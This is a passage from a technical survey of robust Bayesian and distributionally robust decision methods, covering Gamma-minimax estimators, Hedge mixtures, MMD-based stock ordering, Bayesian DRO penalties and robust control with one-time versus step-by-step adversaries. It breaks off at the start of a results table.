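- Priors on the grid must be able to approximate the risk of any prior in the set that uses finitely many models.

The third condition can fail even if the grid eventually comes arbitrarily close to every model. Suppose the risk is 1 at a single model and 0 everywhere else, and the grid never includes that model. The computed worst case is then 0, although the true one is 1. Qiu and Luedtke also consider a constraint so strict that only one model satisfies it. If the grid misses that model, no prior on the grid meets the constraint. They recommend using a continuous risk function to avoid the first problem and building the strict constraint into the definition of the models to avoid the second.

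The proof also assumes that training finds the best estimator on each grid. For the gradient method, Qiu and Luedtke prove only that it gets close to a local minimum of the worst-case risk, and the number of steps in their bound grows with the fourth power of the accuracy required. Both theorems therefore allow a network to settle at a poor local minimum. This is one reason to start from published estimators, since even imperfect training should then improve on them.

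The stopping rule is even weaker. The worst case on a finite grid cannot exceed the true worst case. If the newly added models happen not to raise the grid's worst case, training stops even when the estimator is far from optimal. Qiu and Luedtke acknowledge this and leave a better criterion to future work.

### Tests on species counts and entropy

The simplest test has a known answer. The task is to estimate the mean of a distribution between 0 and 1 from ten observations, knowing only that the prior average of this mean is 0.3. The exact Gamma-minimax rule is 0.072 plus 0.760 times the sample mean, which pulls the estimate towards 0.3. A network that started at the sample mean ended with 0.071 and 0.767, and one that started from random weights had the same Bayes risk, to three decimal places, under the worst-case prior. The test was easier than it looks because the first grid contained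 only distributions on the values 0 and 1, which are the ones the exact worst-case prior uses.

For the species problem, Qiu and Luedtke treated a published survey of 1,088 observations in 188 categories as the true population. They drew samples of 100 from it and predicted how many new categories would appear in a further 200 observations; the average is 48. They also estimated the population's Shannon entropy, a measure of diversity equal to −Σ p log p, where p is each category's share. For each task they tried strong, weak and almost uninformative constraints. The table compares the network's mean squared error with that of the better published estimator for species and the only published estimator used for entropy.

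| Task and prior information | Network, true population | Published, true population | Network, worst-case prior | Published, worst-case prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species, strong | 22 | 146 | 36 | 179 |
| Species, weak | 56 | 146 | 85 | 142 |
| Species, almost none | 76 | 146 | 108 | 119 |
| Entropy, strong | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.045 |
| Entropy, weak | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.056 |
| Entropy, almost none | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.055 | 0.063 |

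The other published species estimator had an error of 265. The strong constraints reduced the typical error, measured in species, from about 12 to about 5. Predicting further ahead than one has sampled is notoriously hard, so prior information can help a lot. The published entropy estimator already converges at the minimax-optimal rate, which leaves less room for improvement. With almost no prior information, the network did slightly worse than this estimator on the true population, because it had been trained for a less favourable prior.

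The species comparison favours the network because all three sets of constraints are centred on 47.5, very close to the true value of 48, and the published estimators do not use this information. Qiu and Luedtke do not compare the network with a rule that ignores the data and always answers 47.5, which would have been useful. They also did not test constraints that were wrong. Moment constraints allow for vague knowledge but offer little protection if that knowledge is false. If the ecologist's figures had come from much richer sites, the adversary would have had to put most of its probability on rich sites too, and the network would have trained mainly on data unlike the real sample.

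### Why the best rule may be random

When estimating a number, one can hedge by choosing a value in between. Many decisions have no middle option. Suppose the email assistant must send a message to either a colleague's work address or home address, and the user is not available to ask. Using the work address when the home address was right has a loss of 4, because the message is private. The opposite mistake has a loss of 2. The probability that the home address is right could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Expected loss is linear in this probability, so the worst case is always at one end of the range:

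| Choice | Expected loss at 0.2 | Expected loss at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Work address | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Home address | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The better fixed choice is the home address, with a worst-case expected loss of 1.6. If the assistant uses the work address with probability 1/3, its expected loss is 1.33 at both ends of the range of priors. Randomising helps because the two choices do badly under different priors, and the opponent must choose a prior before the random draw. An opponent who could see the result of the draw would remove the benefit.

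With squared error, a designer who can average estimators doesn't need to randomise, because the average of several estimates has a squared error no larger than the average of their squared errors. Qiu and Luedtke use this fact in a second algorithm, fictitious play, in which each side repeatedly makes its best reply to the average of the other's past choices. This produces a random mixture of estimators, which they average into a single one. In the test with ten observations, the algorithm recovered the exact coefficients to three decimal places. However, each round requires a complete search for the best estimator, which they found computationally intractable for their networks.

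### Hedge on a small loss table

If the designer only needs to choose among a fixed list of rules, a stronger guarantee is possible. Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, use an algorithm called Hedge to choose the probabilities of a random mixture. Every rule starts with a weight of 1, and its probability is its share of the total weight. In each round, the opponent finds the worst case for the current mixture. Each rule's weight then shrinks according to its own risk in that case:

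$$w_i\leftarrow w_i\,e^{-\eta R_i}$$

The output is the average of the probabilities over all the rounds.

In the address example with η = 0.5, the assistant starts with probability 0.5 on each address. The worst prior for this mixture is 0.8, under which the work address has a loss of 3.2 and the home address 0.4. The weights become e^(−1.6) = 0.20 and e^(−0.2) = 0.82, so the probability of the work address drops to 0.20. The opponent then switches to a prior of 0.2, under which the home address has the higher loss, and the probability of the work address rises to 0.27.

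| Round | Probability of work address | Opponent's prior for home | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.2 | 1.38 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.4 | 1.34 in the worst case |

The averaged mixture has a worst-case loss of 1.34, which is close to the minimum of 1.33 and lower than that of any single round's mixture. The opponent's average choice is a prior of 0.4, under which the assistant's expected loss is at least 1.2, so no rule can have a worst case below 1.2. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues suggest tracking these upper and lower bounds, here 1.34 and 1.2, and stopping once the gap is small enough.

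Three rounds happened to work well here. To guarantee a worst-case risk within ε of the minimum, with I rules whose risks all lie between 0 and M, the theorem sets η = ε/M² and the number of rounds at

$$T=\left\lceil \frac{2M^2\ln I}{\epsilon^2}\right\rceil$$

For the address table with ε = 0.1, this comes to 1,420 rounds. Halving ε quadruples the number of rounds, but doubling the number of rules adds only 2M² ln 2/ε² rounds. Other methods that use the same information cannot do much better, since over a wide range of ε they need a number of rounds proportional to M²/ε².

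Each round also requires the opponent's exact best reply, and finding it can take most of the computation. If the search falls short of the true worst case, the guarantee weakens by the size of the shortfall. If the unknown has finitely many possible values, a single linear programme can find the exact mixture instead, although Hedge may still be faster when the opponent's search takes little computation.

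### A treatment choice with a known answer

Aradillas Fernández and colleagues tested Hedge on the previous section's example of a policy maker with a two-point prior. A trial estimates a policy's effect with a standard error of 1, and the effect in the target population may differ from the effect in the trial population by up to 2. The prior assigns probability one half each to effects of 0.5 and −0.5 in the trial population, but doesn't specify probabilities for the effect in the target population.

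If the trial effect is 0.5, the target effect can be anywhere from −1.5 to 2.5. If a policy maker adopts the policy with probability a, the worst-case regret is the larger of 2.5(1 − a) and 1.5a. It is lowest at a = 0.625, where both equal 0.9375. By symmetry, the best probability for a trial effect of −0.5 is 0.375. Adopting the policy whenever the estimate is positive responds too strongly to the estimate. When the trial effect is 0.5, this rule adopts the policy 69% of the time, for a worst-case regret of 1.04. One exact solution instead raises the probability of adoption gradually from 0 to 1 as the estimate rises from about −1.85 to 1.85.

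Hedge was given 500 rules, each adopting the policy when the estimate passes a given threshold. With a tolerance of 0.1, the algorithm ran for 7,953 rounds in about 25 seconds on a laptop. The result had a worst-case regret of 0.9377, compared with the exact minimum of 0.9375, so the error was much smaller than the guaranteed bound.

A second application was choosing where in Bangladesh to run a trial so that its results would carry over to other places. It was far slower, although it had only three rules. With 38 target sites, 1,734 rounds took 2,310 seconds, because finding each worst case required searching over possible relationships between a site's characteristics and the policy's effect.

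Hedge is guaranteed to do well only relative to the rules on the menu, so if they are all poor, its mixture may be poor too. We can check for this by comparing the mixture's worst-case risk with the lowest Bayes risk that any rule, on the menu or off it, achieves against the opponent's average choice. No rule can have a worst-case risk below that value.

### Why alternating gradient steps can cycle

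It is tempting to save computation by letting each side take a small gradient step in turn, with no full search for the worst case. The address example shows what can go wrong. Let q be the probability of using the work address and h the prior probability that the home address is right. The expected loss is

$$4hq+2(1-h)(1-q)=2-2h-2q+6hq$$

The assistant lowers q in proportion to 6h − 2, and the opponent raises h in proportion to 6q − 2. Both slopes are zero at the solution, q = h = 1/3. But the two sides can circle this point without settling there, because each responds to the other's current value, which then changes. If they start at q = h = 0.4 with a step size of 0.1, q falls to 0.25 and then rises again, and after ten turns q is 0.41 and h is 0.39, close to where they started.

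Averaging over the cycle gives roughly the right answer here because the loss is linear in each side's probabilities, but that reasoning doesn't justify averaging a neural network's weights. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues point out that even when the alternating steps converge, they may reach only a local solution. Qiu and Luedtke avoid this kind of cycling by having the adversary solve its linear programme in full before each step the network takes. Training then lowers the worst-case risk itself, provided the network's steps are small enough.

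### Searching for the prior instead of the rule

All these methods search for a good rule. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, show that one can often start with the prior. They define the generalised entropy of a prior as the smallest expected loss that any rule can achieve under it:

$$H(\pi)=\min_\delta r(\pi,\delta)$$

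If a prior has high generalised entropy H, even the best decision has a high expected loss under that prior. For estimating a number without data under squared-error loss, H is the prior variance. For forecasting probabilities, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, H is the Shannon entropy.

Their theorem applies when the game has a saddle point, a pair of a prior and a rule such that neither side gains by changing its choice alone. The Gamma-minimax rule is then a Bayes rule for the worst-case prior, as in the game described earlier, and this prior also has the greatest generalised entropy in the set. A saddle point exists if the unknown has finitely many values, the loss is bounded, the set of priors is convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and closed (it contains its limits), and the set of achievable risks is closed, as it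 always is with finitely many actions. Grünwald and Dawid also give conditions for infinite problems, including some with unbounded loss.

The theorem is especially useful with moment constraints. Suppose the forecaster knows only that some quantity t(x) has an average of τ. Under mild conditions, the distribution with the greatest Shannon entropy has the form p*(x) = exp(α₀ + αt(x)). If the forecaster states these probabilities, the loss is −α₀ − αt(x). Its expectation is −α₀ − ατ under every distribution with that average, so the opponent cannot raise it by switching to another one.

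Finding the prior does not always determine the rule. In the address example, H is the smaller of 4h and 2(1 − h), which peaks at h = 1/3. At this prior both addresses have an expected loss of 1.33, so every mixture of them is a Bayes rule, but only the one that uses the work address a third of the time is Gamma-minimax. The designer must still find the mixture whose expected loss the opponent cannot raise by changing the prior. This step is unnecessary if the loss function gives each prior only one Bayes rule.

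Because H is concave, any local maximum found in the search over priors is also a global maximum, but each evaluation of H requires computing a new Bayes rule. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues note that when the unknown has finitely many values, Hedge can run with the roles reversed, adjusting the opponent's probabilities and computing a Bayes rule in each round.

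## Stock ordering when the fitted model is wrong

A shop must decide how many units of a perishable product to stock before it knows the demand. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, charge the shop 3 for each unsold unit and 8 for each unit that customers wanted but could not buy. If the shop orders x and demand is ξ, the cost is

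$$f_x(\xi)=3\max(x-\xi,0)+8\max(\xi-x,0)$$

An order of 30 costs 15 if demand is 25 and 40 if demand is 35. Because shortages cost more than leftovers, the best order is the level that demand stays below with probability 8/11, or 0.73. If demand follows a normal distribution with mean 25 and standard deviation 5, the shop should order 28 units, and its expected cost is 18.

The shop has to estimate the mean from past records. Suppose it has 20 records, of which four are errors near 75 and the rest are close to 25. These figures come from one of the paper's experiments. If the shop assumes normal demand with a standard deviation of 5 and starts from a flat prior, its posterior for the mean centres on 35. It orders 38 units, and its actual expected cost is 39, more than twice the minimum.

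More records of the same quality would only make the shop more confident in the wrong mean. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shapiro, Zhou and Lin, 2021) proves that when the model family excludes the distribution generating the data, the posterior converges, under regularity conditions, to the family member with the smallest KL divergence from that distribution. Here that member has a mean of 35.

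### Four ways to hedge a fitted model

P_θ is the model's demand distribution with parameter θ, and Π is the posterior over θ. The table shows what each method minimises to choose x.

| Method | Worst case for an order x |
|---|---|
| Bayesian DRO | $\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Pi}\big[\max_{P:\,\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert P_\theta)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_P[f_x]\big]$ |
| KL ball around the predictive distribution | $\max_P\mathbb{E}_P[f_x]$ subject to $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,\mathbb{E}_\Pi[P_\theta])\le\epsilon$ |
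| Average-KL set | $\max_P\mathbb{E}_P[f_x]$ subject to $\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Pi}[\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert P_\theta)]\le\epsilon$ |
| MMD ball around a robust centre | $\max_P\mathbb{E}_P[f_x]$ subject to $\mathrm{MMD}(P,C)\le\epsilon$ |

In Bayesian DRO, which Shapiro and colleagues introduced, the opponent sees θ and then picks the worst demand distribution near P_θ. The shop averages these worst cases over the posterior. Since the opponent's choice varies with θ, the shop has no single worst-case distribution to inspect. The computation is also slow because it needs many draws of θ and many draws of demand for each θ.

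Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, proposed the two KL sets, each of which gives a single worst case. The first is a ball around the posterior predictive distribution, the average of the model's forecasts over the posterior. The exponential tilting formula applies to it directly if the predictive distribution has thin tails. If the shop also had to estimate the standard deviation, the usual prior would give a Student's t predictive distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the formula gives an infinite worst-case cost at every positive radius. Dellaporta et al. avoid this by replacing the predictive distribution with a finite sample, which gives only an approximate answer.

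The average-KL set avoids this problem for exponential-family models, which include the normal and many other standard distributions. For these models, the set is an ordinary KL ball around one member of the family, with a slightly smaller radius. In the stock example, the average KL divergence is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Pi}[\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert P_\theta)]=\mathrm{KL}\big(P\,\Vert\,N(35,5^2)\big)+\frac{1}{2n}$$

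With 20 records the last term is 0.025, so no distribution satisfies a radius below 0.025.

For the average-KL set to contain the true demand distribution, its radius must be just over 2 nats. But a set of this size also includes a normal distribution with a mean of 45, which is as far from the centre as the true one. Shortages cost more than leftovers, so guarding against this distribution raises the robust order to about 42. The shop's actual expected cost rises from 39 without the hedge to about 50 with it. The guarantee still holds, since the computed worst case is about 56.

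### A centre that discounts outliers

The fourth method, which Dellaporta and colleagues call DRO-RoBAS, changes both the centre and the distance. It gets its centre from a procedure called the posterior bootstrap:

1. Draw a random set of weights for the observations, adding up to one.
2. Find the parameter θ whose distribution P_θ has the smallest MMD from the weighted data.
3. Repeat many times and average the fitted distributions to get the centre C.

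The random weights represent uncertainty about the true demand distribution itself, so the procedure doesn't assume that any P_θ is correct. A shop with prior beliefs about demand can add simulated observations that reflect them. The experiments don't use simulated observations, so their robust centre depends only on the data, the model family and the kernel.

To see why outliers have so little effect, take the kernel exp(−(x − y)²/200), which scores two demand levels as similar if they are within about 10 units of each other. With equal weights, and with the records spread around 25 and 75 as the model expects, the best-fitting mean is the one that maximises

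$$0.8\,e^{-(\theta-25)^2/300}+0.2\,e^{-(\theta-75)^2/300}$$

The score is 0.80 at a mean of 25 and 0.57 at 35. At 25, the errors near 75 are so far from the model's forecasts that they contribute almost nothing, so the fitted mean stays at 25. The ordinary normal fit, however, minimises squared distances, so a record 50 units away has a large influence. The random weights can give the four errors more than half of the total weight, which would move the fit to 75, but this happens only about once in 450 draws. The shop therefore orders close to 28 units.

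Dellaporta and colleagues illustrate the combined effect with a normal model and data containing 20% outliers. They compare the true distribution with a wrong one whose mean is too high:

| Set | Distance of the truth from the centre | Distance of the wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| KL ball around the predictive distribution | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Average-KL set | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| MMD ball around the robust centre | 0.55 | 0.65 |

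Any KL ball large enough to include the truth also includes the wrong model, whereas an MMD ball with a radius of 0.6 includes the truth but not the wrong model. Only the order within each row matters.

The stock example doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from MMD, because the centre changes at the same time. Changing the centre alone would be enough, since a small KL ball around a normal distribution with mean 25 would also contain the true distribution.

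### Computing the worst case with a kernel

The opponent in an MMD ball has no simple tilting formula, so Dellaporta and colleagues use a different dual. It relies on a second definition of MMD, as the largest difference between the averages of any function g under the two distributions, where g is built from the kernel and has norm at most 1. The norm ‖g‖ grows as g becomes larger or less smooth. For every distribution P in the ball, it follows that

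$$\mathbb{E}_P[g]\le\mathbb{E}_C[g]+\epsilon\lVert g\rVert$$

Now choose a constant g₀ and a function g such that g₀ + g(ξ) is at least as high as the cost f_x(ξ) at every demand level. The expected cost under any P in the ball is then at most g₀ + E_C[g] + ε‖g‖. The shop looks for the order and the covering function that make this bound as low as possible:

$$\min_{x,\,g_0,\,g}\; g_0+\mathbb{E}_C[g(\xi)]+\epsilon\lVert g\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_x(\xi)\le g_0+g(\xi)\ \text{for all }\xi$$

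Zhu and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under mild conditions, the lowest bound equals the true worst case. Their theorem doesn't require the cost to be a function built from the kernel, which matters here because the newsvendor cost has a sharp corner.

The problem still has infinitely many constraints and an unknown function g. The experiments average over 900 draws from the centre and enforce the inequality at 200 demand levels. The best g is then a weighted sum of kernels placed at these 1,100 points, so a standard solver can find the weights.

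The worst-case expected cost depends on the highest demand level on the grid, which acts as an upper limit on demand in the computation. With a bounded kernel, an opponent can move 1% of the probability to a demand of one million at an MMD of less than 0.015, which would add about 80,000 to the expected cost. Without an upper limit, the worst case is therefore infinite. A Wasserstein ball of modest radius would rule out moving that much probability so far.

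Dellaporta and colleagues also prove a bound that could help to choose the radius. With high probability, the MMD between the truth and the centre is at most the distance from the truth to the nearest model in the family, which the shop would have to estimate, plus a term proportional to 1/√n. For the 20 observations in their stock experiments, with a Gaussian kernel and 95% confidence, the term from their proof is about 2.1. MMD under such a kernel can never exceed 1.42, so the bound is uninformative at that sample size. The term would fall to 0.1 only with about 9,500 observations. If a share η of the data are outliers, a related bound on the distance to the clean distribution includes a term of 4η, which more data do not reduce.

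### Results for stock and portfolios

Dellaporta and colleagues ran each stock experiment 100 times, with 20 observations for fitting and 50 for testing. They measured the mean and variance of the cost on the test data at a range of radii. Besides the KL methods, they tested an MMD ball centred on the raw data, which helps separate the effect of MMD from that of the robust posterior.

The experiments tested two kinds of misspecification. In the first, demand was equally likely to be near 10 or near 60, but the model assumed a normal distribution, which has only one peak. In the second, 0%, 10% or 20% of the training data were outliers, and the test data had none. There was also a portfolio problem with 100 observations of five assets, with outliers in three of them.

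| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Two demand peaks, one product | The KL methods had high costs. The raw-data ball had a slightly lower mean cost than DRO-RoBAS at most radii below 1, but a higher variance. |
| Two demand peaks, five products | The raw-data ball beat DRO-RoBAS on both mean and variance. |
| Stock, correct model and clean data | Both KL sets beat both MMD methods. |
| Stock, 10% or 20% outliers | DRO-RoBAS had the best trade-off between mean and variance. |
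| Portfolio, 10% or 20% outliers | Outliers did not affect DRO-RoBAS but hurt the other methods. With 10% outliers, the raw-data ball did about as well at radii of 0.2 and above. |

When demand has two peaks, the ordinary posterior in the single-product case centres on a mean near 35, where demand almost never falls. The KL divergence from the truth to the fitted model is nearly 12 nats, so only a very large ball around the fitted model would contain the truth. The posterior bootstrap does much better because some sets of weights favour the lower peak and others the higher one. Its fitted means form two clusters, so the average of the fitted models has two peaks even though each model has one. But the raw data also have two peaks, and a shop can use them directly without fitting a model.

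The outlier experiments provide the strongest evidence for the robust posterior, since the raw-data ball also uses MMD but has the outliers in its centre. However, they assume that the outliers are errors that will not recur. If demand really is near 75 on one day in five, and a shortage costs 27 per unit instead of 8, the best order is 75, with an expected cost of 132. A shop that ignored the high-demand days would order 31 and have an expected cost of 256. The shop cannot tell from the data alone whether the outliers are errors or real demand.

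DRO-RoBAS is also slow. It took 261 to 312 seconds on average to solve one stock decision, compared with 0.3 to 5.6 seconds for the other methods, and sampling the robust posterior took another 16 to 38 seconds. Dellaporta and colleagues suggest speeding it up with standard approximations for large kernel problems, but leave this to future work. They recommend the KL sets when the model is correct or nearly correct, but a shop may have trouble judging whether it is from 20 observations.

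### Why more data help with only one kind of error

The KL methods above place their sets around distributions of demand. *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) also allows for errors in the posterior over θ. The opponent may move the posterior by up to ε and, for each θ, the demand distribution P_θ by up to δ.

For small balls, the effect is a penalty on variability. Shapiro and colleagues derive this for KL divergence. If the cost has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the dual expression for a radius δ is approximately

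$$\lambda\delta+\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}$$

The minimum is at λ = σ/√(2δ), where the expression equals μ + σ√(2δ). Gotoh and colleagues apply such an expansion twice, once to the demand distribution and once to the posterior. Let μ(θ) and σ(θ) be the mean and standard deviation of the cost when the parameter is θ. With KL balls, the worst-case expected cost is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_\Pi[\mu(\theta)]+\sqrt{2\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_\Pi[\sigma(\theta)]+\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\;\mathrm{sd}_\Pi[\mu(\theta)]$$

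The second term is a penalty for likelihood sensitivity and depends on how much the cost varies even when θ is known. The third is a penalty for posterior sensitivity and depends on how much the expected cost varies across the values of θ that are plausible under the posterior. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows to a single value and the third term disappears, but the second remains because demand varies from day to day even when its mean is known.

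In the stock example with clean data and an order of 28, the standard deviation in the third term is about 0.6 with 20 records and less than 0.01 with 2,000. The standard deviation in the second term is about 14 in both cases.

Gotoh and colleagues use a pricing problem in which a seller's expected demand falls as the price rises. Demand has a standard deviation of 3 at any given price. Without any hedge, the best price is 5 and the expected revenue is 12.50. Even if the seller knew the demand curve exactly, the researchers' formula with a likelihood radius of 0.25 would set the price at about 2.90, which reduces expected revenue to about 10.30. So a seller who hedges against a wrong likelihood continues to give up expected revenue, no matter how much data arrive.

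The distance determines which kind of variability the penalty measures. KL and other smooth divergences penalise the standard deviation. If the set instead limits the factor by which the opponent can multiply any probability, the penalty can be the gap between the mean cost and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over a stated worst fraction of cases. Gotoh and colleagues suggest this version for a decision maker who worries mainly about very high costs. One can also use different distances for the posterior and the likelihood.

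These penalties do not correct a badly placed centre. The approximation holds only for small balls, and both of its standard deviations are calculated under the fitted model. If a fifth of 2,000 records were errors, the posterior for mean demand would still centre on 35, with a standard deviation of only 0.11. The posterior penalty would be close to zero, even though the estimate would be wrong by 10 units.

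Recent work separates the two kinds of doubt in designing the set. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) turns the posterior into a set that shrinks as the posterior concentrates on the true model, and uses a separate KL-based adjustment in case the model family excludes the true model. *A Composite Bayesian Risk--Distributionally Robust Optimization Model for Stochastic Programming* (2026) uses a posterior for the mean and covariance, and an ambiguity set for the part of the distribution's shape that the mean and covariance don't determine. This set is built from the distances of past observations from the mean, rescaled by the covariance, so an error in either the mean or the covariance would also distort the set.

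## Control when the prior over the dynamics is wrong

Unlike the shop in the previous section, which places a single order, an investor or a robot acts many times and learns between actions. An adversary could therefore choose the worst case once, at the start, or again at every step. Blanchet, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control*, argue for the one-time adversary. They study diffusions, processes that combine a steady drift with continuous random noise. The controller does not know the drift but has a prior over it.

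### An investor who does not know the mean return

Suppose an investor divides her wealth between a savings account with interest rate r and a stock with an unknown mean return B. If she holds an amount π of the stock at time t, her wealth X changes over a short interval by

$$dX_t=rX_t\,dt+\pi_t(B-r)\,dt+\pi_t\sigma\,dW_t$$

where σ is the stock's volatility, which she knows, and dW is random noise. She can update her prior for B as she watches the price, but she learns slowly. With a yearly volatility of 0.4, which is the value in one of the paper's simulations, the average return over T years has a standard error of 0.4/√T. Reducing this to 0.05 would take 64 years, so her prior matters for as long as she is likely to invest.

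It also strongly affects what she does. If she knew B and had the utility function x^α/α, the best share of her wealth to hold in the stock would be (B − r)/((1 − α)σ²). With r = 0.05 and α = 0.5, this share is 63% for a mean return of 0.10 and 125% for 0.15, so with the higher estimate she would borrow to invest.

Let Z_π(b) be the expected utility of her final wealth if she follows policy π and the mean return is b. An ordinary Bayesian investor maximises the average of Z_π(b) under her prior μ. Blanchet and colleagues let an adversary replace μ with another prior ν before trading starts:

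$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\mathrm{KL}(\nu\Vert\mu)\le\delta}\;\int Z_\pi(b)\,\nu(db)$$

The adversary can change how likely each mean return is, but not how prices behave once the mean return is given.

### Evaluating a policy by simulation

For a fixed policy, the exponential tilting formula from the labour example gives the worst case, with the signs reversed because the investor maximises:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\delta-\lambda\log\int e^{-Z_\pi(b)/\lambda}\,\mu(db)\Big\}$$

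Blanchet and colleagues warn against the shortcut of putting the utility from each simulated price path into the exponential in place of the average Z_π(b). If the prior allows only one mean return, the adversary has nothing to change, and the worst case is the expected utility. The shortcut would give a lower figure, because it also lets the adversary make unlucky price paths more common.

The correct formula is harder to estimate. For each b, the computer must average over many paths before it takes the exponential, and the exponential of a noisy average is too high on average. Simulating thousands of paths for every b would reduce this bias at great expense. Blanchet and colleagues remove it with a randomised multilevel estimator:

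1. Draw a mean return b from the prior, and compute exp(−Z/λ) using the average utility Z of a small batch of paths, such as eight.
2. Draw a random level N, with high levels increasingly rare, and simulate 2^(N+1) paths.
3. Compute the exponential for the average of all these paths. Subtract the mean of the exponentials for the odd-numbered and even-numbered halves.
4. Divide this difference by the probability of drawing level N, and add it to the result of step 1.

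The difference in step 3 measures how much the bias falls when the number of paths doubles. Dividing by the probability of the level compensates for how rarely the computer reaches it, so the corrections remove the whole bias on average. The ratio of each level's probability to the previous level's must be between 1/4 and 1/2. A ratio above 1/2 would make the expected number of paths infinite, and one below 1/4 could make the variance infinite. With the paper's settings, the ratio is 0.35 and each b needs about 35 paths on average.

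When n draws of b are averaged, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the usual rate for simulation. The conditions for this include a prior with bounded support and a utility that is bounded below. In a test with five possible mean returns, the standard deviation of the estimate was 0.040 with 100 draws, 0.012 with 1,000 and 0.004 with 10,000.

This guarantee applies to evaluating a given policy. To find a good policy, the algorithm alternates between adjusting λ and improving the policy. The joint problem is highly non-convex, so the search may not find the best policy.

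### Two periods and two kinds of adversary

A small example shows the difference between the adversaries. A good stock rises in 80% of periods and a bad one in 30%. The investor can buy at the start of each of two periods, gaining 10 if the stock rises in that period and losing 10 if it falls. On average, she therefore gains 6 per purchase if the stock is good and loses 4 if it is bad. She sees the first price change whether or not she buys.

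Her baseline prior gives the stock a 0.5 probability of being good. A KL ball with a radius of 0.131 nats lets this probability vary from 0.25 to 0.75. The one-time adversary picks a value from this range at the start, and the same stock trades in both periods. The step-by-step adversary can do the same, or it can also swap in a new stock before the second period and choose that stock's probability of being good from the same range.

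| Plan | Expected gain at 0.5 | Worst case, one-time adversary | Worst case, step-by-step adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy in both periods | 2.0 | −3.0 | −3.9 |
| Buy first, then again only after a rise | 2.8 | −1.2 | −2.1 |
| Wait, then buy only after a rise | 1.8 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Never buy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian investor buys at once. An investor facing the one-time adversary waits for a rise, because even if the stock had only a 0.25 probability of being good at the start, a rise lifts this to 0.47 and makes buying worthwhile. The step-by-step adversary defeats this plan by using two different priors. It first makes a good stock likely, so that the price usually rises and an investor following the plan buys, and then swaps in a stock that is probably bad. An investor facing this adversary can't rely on what she learned in the first period, so she never buys.

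The step-by-step problem is easier because the investor can solve it one period at a time. Whatever happened in the first period, the adversary can bring in a stock with a probability of 0.25 of being good, on which a purchase loses 1.5 on average. She should therefore stay out in the second period and, by the same calculation, in the first. Working backwards like this is called dynamic programming. Against the one-time adversary, she cannot solve the second period alone, because a prior that hurts her after a rise also affects how often the price rises. She has to compare whole plans, and their number grows very quickly with the number of periods.

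### What the investor loses when the adversary moves only once

Suppose the investor may also bet against the stock in the second period, gaining 10 if it falls and losing 10 if it rises. Her best plan against the one-time adversary is now to wait, then buy after a rise or bet against the stock after a fall. This plan guarantees an expected gain of 2.1, and the worst prior for it is 0.25.

Now the price falls, and she recalculates. The worst prior for a bet against the stock is 0.75, which falls to 0.46 after the update. The bet then has an expected loss of about 0.6, so she abandons the plan and stays out. The plan was sound in advance because a prior of 0.75 also made a rise likely, and her gains after a rise would have more than covered the loss. After the fall, those gains are no longer possible. An investor who expects to recalculate can guarantee only 0.3. Drawing a new ball of the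 same radius around the updated baseline would not help, because she would still refuse the bet.

This is the dynamic inconsistency of the email example, spread over time. The investor could fix it by committing to her plan, or by adopting the worst-case prior of 0.25 as her own and updating it in the usual way. The updated prior would lead her to buy after a rise and bet against the stock after a fall, as planned. This second remedy works only if the order of moves doesn't matter, which Blanchet and colleagues say is true of the investment problem. Even then, the computation is easy only if the ordinary Bayesian problem has a closed-form solution. A policy found by dynamic programming against a step-by-step adversary needs neither remedy, because it is the best policy from every later point.

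### Robust Markov decision processes

Much of the work on step-by-step adversaries uses Markov decision processes, in which an action in the current state yields a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state. In a robust Markov decision process, these transition probabilities may lie anywhere in an ambiguity set. The usual assumption, called (s,a)-rectangularity, lets the adversary choose separately for every state s and action a. The value of a state then satisfies

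$$v(s)=\max_a\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\big(r_{s,a}+\gamma\,p^{\top}v\big)$$

where γ discounts later rewards. A computer can solve this by starting from a guess for v and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes the alternative. With a general ambiguity set, finding the worst case is NP-hard even for a fixed policy, and the best policy may have to randomise and remember the whole history. With rectangular sets, some optimal policy always takes one fixed action in each state.

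An (s,a)-rectangular adversary, which chooses transition probabilities separately for each state-action pair, can be unrealistically strong. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example in which one action leads to a good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. A controller who picks between the actions by tossing a fair coin reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. But the adversary can set both probabilities to zero, which no value of p allows.

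### How much the one-time adversary helped in tests

Blanchet and colleagues compared the two adversaries in simulated markets and on S&P 500 stocks. The Sharpe ratio in the table is the average return above the interest rate divided by its standard deviation. The last column gives the result for an investor who knew the true mean return or its true distribution.

| Test and measure | Ordinary Bayes | Step-by-step | One-time | Truth known |
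|---|---|---|---|---|
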